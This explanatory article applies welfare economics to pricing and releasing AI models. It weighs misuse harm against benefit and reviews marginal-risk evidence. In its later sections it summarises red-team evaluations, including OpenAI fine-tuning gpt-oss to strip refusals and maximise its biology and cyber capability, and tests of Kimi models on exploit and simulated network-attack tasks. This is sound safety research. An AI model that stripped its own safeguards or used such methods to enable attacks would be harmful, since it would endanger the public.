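# Misuse Externalities and the Economic Case for Free Access to AI Models

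## Why does economics recommend free or nearly free access to a trained AI model?

The economic case for free access to AI models applies an old result from welfare economics. The standard advice is to charge users the marginal cost, which is the cost of serving one more person, and no more. One person's use of a trained AI model leaves no less of it for others, and copying the model costs almost nothing, so the advice implies that copies should be nearly free. This reasoning assumes, among other things, that people who use the model harm nobody else. Some users commit fraud, break into computer systems or look for help with weapons, and much of the dispute over free access concerns how far such harms change the advice.

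### Nonrival goods

Unlike a loaf of bread, a theorem or a television signal is nonrival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less of it for others. The American economist Paul Samuelson gave the idea its modern form in 1954, when he defined a public good as one whose consumption by one person "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption". Minasian (1963), in *The Case of a Pure Public Good*, a critical paper from the RAND Corporation, reproduces that definition along with an argument that Samuelson built on it in 1958, when American regulators were deciding whether to permit subscription television. A broadcaster can scramble its signal to shut out households that do not pay, but Samuelson argued that this does not make television an ordinary product with an ordinary price. The marginal cost of one extra family tuning in is "literally zero", so a fee that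 keeps a family away deprives that family of some pleasure and saves nobody anything.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, applied the same reasoning to knowledge. He argued that a new production method, once discovered, should be free to everyone apart from the cost of transmitting it. Any higher price keeps some people from using it when they could have done so at no cost to anyone else.

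The television case combines two properties, rivalry and excludability, which *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) distinguishes. Rivalry is a property of the technology. Excludability, the owner's power to keep others from using a good, depends on the legal system as well. Computer code is nonrival whatever the law provides, but encryption or a ban on copying can make it excludable. The same is true of an AI model, so its developer can choose who may use it and at what price.

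### Who pays for the first copy

Arrow recognized that an invention is put to best use when its price is zero, but that nobody then has a reason to invest in making one. Private firms address this problem by using patents, secrecy and other means to charge for use, and to the extent that they succeed, people use the invention too little.

Romer's version of the point is a short piece of algebra. Take a disk-drive design that needed 10,000 hours of engineering. A $10 million factory with 100 workers turns out 100,000 drives a year from it. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output, and the engineers need not design the drive again. If *A* stands for the design, *X* for the factories and workers, and *F* for output, then multiplying *X* by any number λ multiplies output by the same number:

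*F*(*A*, λ*X*) = λ*F*(*A*, *X*)

It follows that *F* = *X* · ∂*F*/∂*X*. This means that if the firm pays for its factories and workers at the value each adds at the margin, those payments use up all its revenue. A firm that sells drives at marginal cost can therefore pay its wages and interest but has nothing left to cover the cost of the 10,000 hours. To recover that cost from sales, it has to charge more than marginal cost.

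### What a trained model costs

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them using large amounts of data. The developer pays for training once per model, and copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Running the model to answer requests is called inference, and it costs money each time because every request uses chip time and electricity.

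AI companies' accounts show both kinds of cost. The research group Epoch AI has compiled figures for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and the others come from stock-market listing documents.

| $ millions | Revenue | Compute for research and training | Compute for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
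| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 4,100 | 2,700 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 53 | 142 | 38 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 27 | 183 | 9 |

None of the three earned enough, after paying for inference, to cover its research computing, let alone its staff. If Anthropic had charged only the cost of inference for the same volume of use, it would have taken in $2.7 billion and had no revenue left to cover the other $4.1 billion. The upfront cost also includes much more than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites an earlier estimate that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for research and experiments, and the smaller part for those runs.

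Sales can close the gap if prices are well above marginal cost. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 reached $16.3 billion, fourteen times the figure a year earlier. Revenue exceeded the company's compute and infrastructure expense by more than $7 billion, and its operating loss fell to $693 million.

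*Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) classes language models as quasi-public goods, which are nonrival but excludable and can serve millions of people at near-zero marginal cost. This common description fits a copy of the weights but is too strong for use of a running model, since inference absorbed 60 cents of every dollar that Anthropic earned in 2025. The paper's formal model also allows for a congestion point, beyond which users get in each other's way. When every chip is busy, one customer's request delays another's, which adds to the marginal cost of a request.

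Economics therefore recommends making the weights free and charging users of a running model about what the computing costs.

### Open weights and hosted access

Developers let people use their models in two main ways. With open weights, the developer publishes the model file, and anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot recall it afterwards. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers and customers send requests to it over the internet, so the provider can charge for each request, monitor use and cut a customer off. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) treats openness as a matter of degree, since a host can also offer documentation and tools for adapting a model that it never releases. Companies move along this scale in both directions. Meta released the weights of its Llama models widely through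 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. OpenAI keeps its flagship models proprietary but has added an open-weight family, gpt-oss.

Supporters of open weights claim benefits beyond the low price. In a public letter of July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations argued that open weights strengthen competition, make models easier to adapt and spare customers from depending on one supplier. Many signatories have a commercial stake, but the evidence of adaptation is solid. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Open weights can also protect privacy, because a hospital that runs a model on its own machines need not send patient records to anyone. Outside researchers can examine and alter the parameters themselves, whereas they see mainly a hosted model's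 answers. Some advocates also argue that wide access improves security by helping defenders. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that the EU's AI Act already grants legal exemptions to "open-source" models, although the term remains ambiguous.

### The loss from a high price

An invented example shows how much value can be lost when a price is above marginal cost. Suppose a million people could use a trained model, and the most each would pay for it is spread evenly between $0 and $100 a month. At a monthly price of *P* dollars, 10,000 × (100 − *P*) people subscribe, so the demand curve is a straight line. Running the model costs $20 a month per subscriber.

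A monopolist that charges everyone the same price sets *P* to maximize (*P* − 20) × 10,000 × (100 − *P*), which gives $60, halfway between $20 and $100.

| Monthly price | Subscribers | Value to users above what they pay | Developer's earnings above running cost | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (marginal cost) | 800,000 | $32 million | $0 | $0 |
| $40 | 600,000 | $18 million | $12 million | $2 million |
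| $60 (monopoly) | 400,000 | $8 million | $16 million | $8 million |

At $60, part of what users lose goes to the developer, which does not reduce the total value. The $8 million in the last column is value that nobody receives, because 400,000 people who would pay between $20 and $60, more than it costs to serve them, go without. With a straight-line demand curve and a constant running cost, a single-price monopolist always eliminates a quarter of the available value. Real demand curves are seldom straight, so the quarter is an illustration, not an estimate of the loss in the AI market.

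If training costs $12 million for each month of the model's useful life, a price of $20 leaves the developer short by that whole amount, while a price of $40 covers it exactly and wastes only $2 million. The need to pay for training therefore justifies some margin over running cost, but not the full monopoly price. If training cost $20 million a month instead, no single price would cover it, because even the monopolist earns only $16 million. A private developer restricted to one price would never train the model, even though it would be worth $32 million a month to its users. Economists turn to public funding or prizes in such cases. In what Arrow called an ideal socialist economy, the inventor's reward would have no connection with what users pay.

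Sellers can partly remedy this by charging an entry fee and then pricing each use at marginal cost. ArtsJournal's *we switched round and round til half past dawn* (2014), a blog post on cable television, gives the example of a museum ticket, where visitors pay at the door and then see as many rooms as they like. An AI subscription with cheap requests works the same way. People who have paid the fee use the model as much as they should, but the fee still deters those who would have used it only a little.

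Publishing the weights pushes the price in the example towards $20, because any company with enough chips can run the model and customers will not pay one host $60 if another charges $25. Arrow described how this happens with information in general. Without special legal protection, a single buyer can reproduce the information and destroy the seller's monopoly. A developer that publishes its weights can still charge for running them, as Alibaba does with Qwen, but it competes with every other host and has to fund most of the training from other sources.

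### What the argument assumes

Minasian objected that Samuelson's rule takes the programme as given. If a station broadcast nothing but a constant beep, the use of resources would be optimal under the rule as long as tuning in was free. What gets made depends on who pays for it, so a rule that ignores this cannot be used to choose between good programmes and bad ones. The objection counts against making free access a standing policy, because investors deciding whether to fund the next model will look at what the last one was allowed to earn. The argument for free access to an existing model still holds, since the training money is already spent and another user costs only the computing.

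Developers may also respond to an openness rule by changing their prices. Xu and colleagues model a case in which a developer keeps its fee low and its model partly closed so that firms building products on the model gain experience with it and stay. If a regulator then requires full openness, these firms can leave too easily for the low fee to be worthwhile, so the developer raises it. Early use of the model can then fall even though the model is more open, and total welfare drops if that loss outweighs the later gain from easier switching. This result is theoretical and holds only under certain conditions. It can disappear when firms can carry their experience over to a rival's model.

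The worked example also assumes that people's willingness to pay measures what the model is worth to them. Arrow doubted this for information generally, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have it, and by then they have no need to buy it. Free trials reduce this problem for AI models.

Misuse calls into question the assumption that each person's use of a model affects nobody else. Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the buyer and seller an externality. The textbook example is a factory whose smoke damages the lungs of people downwind. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote the economist E. K. Hunt, who thought this example misleading because most everyday acts of production and consumption involve externalities. If Hunt was right, the assumption is rarely strictly true, and what matters for a given good is how large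 the effects on others are and whether they are harmful or beneficial. If AI use spreads knowledge to people other than the user, for instance, that benefit would be a reason to set the price below the cost of computing.

The standard remedy for external harms is a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an activity does to outsiders. If each tonne of steel does $5 of damage to the neighbours, a tax of $5 a tonne adds that damage to the price, and people stop buying steel that is worth less to them than its full cost. The rule of pricing at marginal cost still holds, provided that the cost includes the harm to outsiders. A swindler who uses a $20-a-month model to write fraudulent letters pays for the chips and electricity but not for the victims' losses.

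## What changes when some users do harm?

Once the victims' losses count as a cost, the rule for access needs another term. One more person should have access to a model when the benefit to that person exceeds the cost of serving them plus the harm that their use can be expected to do to others. With *b* for the benefit, *c* for the serving cost and *h* for the expected external harm, the condition is

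*b* > *c* + *h*

"Expected" means that a possible loss is weighted by its probability. An applicant with one chance in a thousand of causing $50,000 of damage has an *h* of $50. If the model is worth $60 to that person and costs $20 to serve, the total cost is $70, so they should go without it even though they would pay the $20. For most people *h* is close to zero, and the condition reduces to the old advice to charge marginal cost.

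Neither the buyer nor the seller has much reason to take *h* into account. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that when a developer releases a model that makes cyber attacks easier, most of the cost falls on victims and institutions, so the developer does not fully weigh it when deciding on release and access.

### Why one price cannot apply the rule

A single tax worked for steel because every tonne did the same $5 of damage. Two requests to an AI model can look alike and cost the same to answer, but do very different amounts of harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of asking for the most effective ways to hack a network. A criminal or a security professional looking for weak points to repair might ask this, and the developer often lacks the context to tell which of them is asking.

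To see how misuse affects pricing, suppose a million legitimate users value a year's use of a model at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $400, and each costs $20 a year to serve. Another 100 people would deliberately use the model to harm others. Each of these misusers would pay up to $5,000 for it and would cause $2 million of expected harm, such as a 10% chance of a $20 million loss.

At a price of $20, the 950,000 legitimate users who value the model at more than $20 subscribe. Their gains are spread evenly from $0 to $380 and average $190, for a total of $180.5 million. The misusers also subscribe and do $200 million of harm. Access at marginal cost therefore produces a net loss of $19.5 million a year.

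To apply the corrected rule, the seller would have to charge a legitimate user $20 and a misuser $2,000,020. A single price for both that is above $20 and up to $5,000 does worse than $20, because higher prices drive away legitimate users before misusers.

| Price per year | Legitimate subscribers | Gain from legitimate use | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 950,000 | $180.5 million | $200 million | −$19.5 million |
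| $100 | 750,000 | $172.5 million | $200 million | −$27.5 million |
| $200 | 500,000 | $140 million | $200 million | −$60 million |
| $400 | 0 | $0 | $200 million | −$200 million |
| Above $5,000 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The gain in the third column includes the provider's earnings above serving cost, except those from misusers, which are always below $500,000.

Raising the price from $20 to $200 drives away 450,000 legitimate users but no misusers. A lottery that turned away half of all applicants would do better than this price increase, because it would halve both the gains and the harm, leaving a net loss of $9.75 million. Only a price above $5,000 improves on $20, and at that price nobody subscribes. With a single price, the practical choice is therefore between serving everyone at cost and serving no one, and on these numbers serving no one is better by $19.5 million. A seller who could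 recognise and refuse the 100 misusers would produce a gain of $180.5 million.

The example assumes that misusers will outbid everyone else, which is true only of some kinds of misuse. Spammers work on thin margins, and Anderljung and Hazell mention that Twitter said it introduced a monthly fee for automated access partly to shut out bots. But a subscription fee is unlikely to stop people who would sacrifice a great deal to cause enormous destruction.

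### Whose gains count, and which numbers matter

The calculation leaves out what misusers gain. Welfare economics usually counts everyone's gains, but economists disagree about whether to count gains from crime. One argument for counting them is that theft transfers money rather than destroying it. If a swindler takes $1,000, the swindler gains what the victim loses, and society's net loss is the fear and the effort wasted on both sides. The opposing argument is that a society that forbids an act has already decided to give no weight to the profit or pleasure in it.

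Counting the misusers' own gains makes little difference in this example. A misuser who would be willing to pay $5,000 and is charged $20 gains $4,980, so a hundred misusers gain $498,000, and counting this reduces the annual loss from $19.5 million to $19.0 million. It would matter much more for a crime that mainly moves money from one person to another, because the offender might be willing to pay nearly as much for the model as the victims lose.

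Deciding who belongs among the hundred is harder. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, but they concede that "harmful" depends on values and that misuse is a contentious, political concept. They therefore consider only cases that large parts of society would condemn. A government that considers a dissident's leaflets harmful will reach a different total for the same users.

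The sign of the result is fragile as well. In the table below, each row changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | In the example | Access at marginal cost breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| Number of misusers | 100 | about 90 |
| Expected harm from each | $2 million | $1.805 million |
| Potential legitimate users | 1 million | 1.108 million |
| Highest value to a legitimate user | $400 | about $439 |
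| Serving cost | $20 | $0 |

Changing any of the first four numbers by about a tenth is enough to reverse the result. Nobody knows that precisely how many people will misuse a real model, or how much harm each will do, so the example is not enough to determine whether any actual model should be open to all. It does show that the harm from one misuser among 9,500 subscribers can cancel out the gains of all the rest.

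Anderljung and Hazell propose a "Value Ratio" for this comparison. It is the number of misuses divided by the number of uses, multiplied by the average harm of a misuse divided by the average value of a use. Counting each subscriber as one use, the example gives

(100 / 950,000) × ($2,000,000 / $190) ≈ 1.11

When the ratio is above 1, the harm exceeds the benefit. The ratio also counts benefits to people other than the user, which the example omits. If each legitimate subscriber's work gave other people $21 in benefits a year, the loss would disappear. The $2 million should include only harm that the misuser could not have done with another tool.

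### Hazardous capabilities as public bads

A model's ability to help people break into computer networks is nonrival, just like its ability to help them write contracts. One attacker's use of it doesn't leave less for the next. Economists call something a public bad when it is harmful and nonrival, and when it is hard to stop people from using it or suffering from it. A hazardous capability in published weights fits that description.

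Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2021 case in which two researchers altered MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules and normally penalises toxicity, so that it favoured toxicity instead. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some of which the program predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons such as VX. The researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, and their experiment used up nothing that someone else would need to repeat it.

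Air pollution is the textbook public bad because everyone downwind breathes the same smoke. But its source is rival, since a tonne of coal burned in one power station cannot be burned in another. A regulator can therefore meter the coal or the chimneys, and emissions end when the plant shuts down. Some damage may last, as with carbon dioxide, but the plant adds no more. Published weights have no single source to shut down. As Bostrom put it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Everyone who downloads the weights has the complete capability and can copy it to others, and someone who has never heard of the developer can begin misusing it years later.

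Hosted access is more like the power station, because the provider can shut it down. The running example shows roughly what that option is worth. Suppose there are either 50 misusers or 150, with equal probability, and the first year of operation reveals which. The expected loss that year is $19.5 million, as before, under either form of access. After that, the model gains $80.5 million a year if there are 50 misusers and loses $119.5 million a year if there are 150. A host can continue in the first case and stop in the second, so its second year is worth $40.25 million on average. Published weights stay in use in both cases, so their second year brings another expected loss of $19.5 million. Over two years, hosting has an expected gain of $20.75 million and publication an expected loss of $39 million. This assumes that the host can detect the misuse and that users value the two forms of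 access equally, though many have reasons to prefer open weights, such as privacy and freedom from a single supplier.

Publication also changes the question that the rule has to answer. A host can ask whether *b* exceeds *c* + *h* for one customer at a time. A developer deciding whether to publish makes a single decision for everybody, so it has to compare the total gains of all future users with the total harm. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes the comparison for a release policy *r* as

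*W*(*r*) = ∫ e^(−ρ*t*) [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

Here *b*(*t*) is the flow of benefits at time *t*, and *H*(*t*) is the flow of expected harm. The factor e^(−ρ*t*) gives later years less weight, at a discount rate ρ. The last term, *I*, is a one-time loss for lasting damage that the two flows don't include. In the baseline, Commey sets *I* at zero for controlled access and above zero for open weights, because no one can recall the copies. For weights released with few restrictions, *I* is 0.52, which is more than a year's benefits of 0.40. Commey offers these values only as illustrations. The model also allows for one-time losses from a hosted system, for example if intruders compromise the provider or a government captures it.

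### When the capability needs something scarce

Commey contrasts model weights with the cheap drones used in Ukraine. Drones also spread a military capability widely, but each one has to be built, transported, operated and maintained. The need for physical inputs can also limit the harm from knowledge, even after it has spread everywhere.

Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in 1933, and other scientists would soon have had the same idea. But a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom counts nine states with nuclear weapons, and no other group is believed ever to have had one. He then imagines that a bomb could have been made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could have tried to ban nuclear physics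 or confiscate glass, but the method would still have become known, and many cities would have been destroyed, some by people who only wanted to see what would happen.

Suppose that the harm in the running example requires a scarce material that only ten of the hundred misusers can obtain. The harm falls to $20 million, and access at marginal cost gains $160.5 million. This is one reason to judge capabilities separately. A chemical attack requires ingredients, and Anderljung and Hazell note that export controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention focus more on chemicals than on information about making them. An attack on a computer network can require little more than a computer and the skill a model might supply.

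### Earlier work on dangerous knowledge

Harmful knowledge was a problem before language models existed. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The danger can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a general idea, because a capable developer who learns that something is possible may work out the details alone. Even public information can become more dangerous when somebody draws attention to it, because an adversary has to choose among a huge number of possible methods.

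These distinctions suggest that keeping weights private is only partial secrecy. A developer that does so but announces what its model can do still tells rivals and criminals what is achievable. Trying to suppress information can also backfire. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after British prime minister Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

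Bostrom argues that in many cases the best response to dangerous information is to do nothing rather than keep it secret, because the benefits of information may be so large that society still invests too little in it even after accounting for every hazard. Under the access rule, this means that access can be right even when *h* is above zero.

In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) formally model the same trade-off for a government deciding when to release information that terrorists might use. In one version, officials and terrorists both search for weak points, officials to defend them and terrorists to attack them, and general information speeds up both searches. Shapiro and Siegel criticise earlier discussions for focusing mainly on how easily a terrorist could exploit the information, a question that leaves out the benefits of release. Their test is whether release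 adds more to expected losses from attacks than to security, science and good government.

Shapiro and Siegel conclude that releasing information is often the better policy when a government can draw on the wider society to use it better than terrorists can. One of their cases is border security. Two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could get past an American entry system by degrading the quality of their prints. With the same data, the researchers found a remedy that worked even against terrorists who knew about it, which was to take more fingerprints from anyone whose prints were poor. However, Shapiro and Siegel's model assumes a government that seeks only the public good, and the fingerprint flaw had a ready solution. Where there is no remedy to find, release helps the attacker's search much more than the defender's.

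### Larger gains and larger losses

Because a model is nonrival, both its benefits and its harms can grow with the number of people who have it. *Beyond Release* (2025) observes that easier access brings in more legitimate users and more misusers, and also affects the ability to intervene. Suppose ten countries like the one in the running example get access at marginal cost. Legitimate users gain $1.805 billion and victims lose $2 billion, so the net loss is $195 million, ten times the loss in one country. If each misuser did $1 million of harm instead, one country would gain $80.5 million and ten would gain $805 million. Nonrivalry increases the size of the net gain or loss but doesn't determine which of the two occurs, so it is not by itself an argument for restriction.

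Zhang and Zhang find that firms keep their AI models more closed than is best for society, though the running example might suggest the opposite. This is partly because, in their equations, greater openness directly increases the benefits that spill over to other people, while the harms grow with usage and market share and a firm can reduce them by spending on safety. The equations have no direct term for misuse that a firm could stop if it hosted its model but can't stop once it has published it. Adding one would weaken the conclusion, and might reverse it if that misuse were severe enough.

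The harms may also arrive sooner than the benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links" slow the gains from automation. Our desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, yet we are nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because people still have to do the work that computers cannot. But damaging a single link can cause great harm, and a misuser with a model that excels at software engineering might do so by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory. Jones's argument concerns a large acceleration of economic growth, and the $190 that an average subscriber gains in the running example does not depend on one. The argument therefore gives more reason to discount distant promises than to discount the value people already get.

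Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions to test how much the best policy depends on misuse and on the benefits of release. Controlled access was the best policy in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% of those in the highest quarter. The size of the benefits mattered about as much, with controlled access best in 31.5% of combinations where they were smallest and 6.5% where they were largest. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of all the combinations, but in 7.7% when Commey narrowed the ranges and 32.3% when Commey widened them.

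## How much harm does releasing one more model add?

The running example attributes $2 million of expected harm to each misuser. Part of that harm might happen anyway, because the misuser could turn to an older model, a search engine or a textbook. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed counting only an open model's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what closed models and earlier technology already make possible.

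If the hundred misusers could have done half the damage without the model, its release adds $100 million of harm instead of $200 million. Legitimate users still gain $180.5 million, so the net loss of $19.5 million becomes a net gain of $80.5 million. The release breaks even if misusers could have done just under a tenth of the damage without the model.

The benefits of release should also exclude what users could have gotten from an older model. If an older model would have given legitimate users half of their $180.5 million, the release adds only $90.25 million of benefit against $100 million of harm, which is again a net loss. A substitute that serves everybody equally well reduces benefit and harm by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger. It strengthens the case for release only if misusers can fall back on it more easily than other people can.

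*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues recommend for the analysis. The analyst specifies the threat, the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place, then gives evidence of the added, or marginal, risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven commonly feared kinds of misuse, they found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right measure for judging openness. Practice has been slower to change, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with the alternatives.

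### A trial with novices

The most direct way to measure what a model adds is to give it to some people and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet but no language models, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

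Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to estimate the models' effect on completion precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Partial progress is more informative, and the models seem to have helped with it. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this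 pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

These ratios give a rough estimate of the added harm in the running example. If harm rises in proportion to success, a model that multiplies success by *R* accounts for a share 1 − 1/*R* of the harm that people do with it. When *R* is 1.42, the share is about 30%, so the model adds about $59 million of the $200 million in harm. When *R* is 2.62, the share is about 62%, or $124 million. Both figures are below the $180.5 million that legitimate users gain.

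However, the ratios describe novices using models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The trial will stay relevant longer as a warning that results from computer tasks may not carry over to the laboratory. Many studies of novices use only computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for instance, gave 57 novices multiple-choice, written and coding tasks. Models already did very well on biology benchmarks of that kind before Hong and colleagues ran their trial, yet in the laboratory both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

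### Testing gpt-oss before release

A developer about to publish weights can seldom wait for a trial like this, and it also has to allow for what people will do to the model after downloading it. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers therefore modified the model as a capable misuser might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train this one further. The researchers used extra training to cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyber attack.

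Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with what people could already use. The baseline for open weights was three Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For hosted access, it was a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests. The altered gpt-oss scored slightly higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points above the DeepSeek model. It was generally the most capable open model in biology. The unaltered gpt-oss stood out less. When all the open models were tested without a web browser, an existing one scored at or near its level on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release posed "a minimal marginal risk".

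OpenAI also applied a standard that does not depend on rivals. It rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group decided that even the altered model did not reach "High" in either biology or cyber attack.

The comparison has errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what misusers could already do with open weights and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. They also used a version of o3 that does not refuse, which represented the most anyone could get from the hosted model by evading its safeguards. The test therefore underestimated what gpt-oss would add for misusers who cannot evade those safeguards.

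### The lag between closed and open models

Hosted models are imperfect substitutes as long as their safeguards work, so it matters how long a capability stays behind those safeguards before an open model matches it. Evaluators estimate this delay by finding the closed model that an open one equals and comparing their release dates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did it in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). At Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) tracked general capability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* tracked cyber capability.

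| Evaluator | Open models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

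Whether open models are catching up depends on the test. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber capability for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. Edwards and Emberson found that the gap in general capability widened slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four.

An open model that only matches an older closed model can still add harm, because it may be cheaper to run. In one of AISI's simulated attacks, a long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as Opus 4.5, but someone with $85 could make about 70 attempts with it.

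### Kimi K3 and its successor

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the two government institutes had tested before the weights came out. Their results show how much the estimate of added harm depends on which model is treated as the substitute for K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on 41 tasks that involve turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model until then, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The institutes also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 step 17 and the leading American models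 step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

K3 therefore didn't let anyone do more than the best closed models already allowed, but it was a clear advance over the best weights that anyone could already download. The security company Irregular reached a similar verdict in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 solved problems in a set where GLM-5.2 had solved none, but it had no verified solutions on the hardest set.

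For most misusers, the right baseline is somewhere between the two. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off, but the public gets them with safeguards on. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run K3, so not everyone who downloads it can use it. The simulated network was also an easy target because it had no active defenders and had deliberately been given a way in.

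Real attacks provide limited evidence about marginal risk. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites press accounts of break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals use open models, but nobody knows what this attacker would have achieved with something else.

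In October 2026 Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, along with a marginal-risk rule of its own. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company tries to avoid publishing weights that are better at cyberattacks than every existing model, open or closed. It had removed cyber-related material from the training data while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot released the weights in November.

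A month later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three simulated networks with stronger defences than before. On one of them, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Those counts are too small to rank the two models, and neither completed the attack on the hardest network.

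Removing the cyber material evidently did not keep K3.1 Pro far from the frontier, though the model might have scored higher with it. Similarly, OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related training data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no resulting weakness in biology when they compared gpt-oss with a similar model trained on the full amount.

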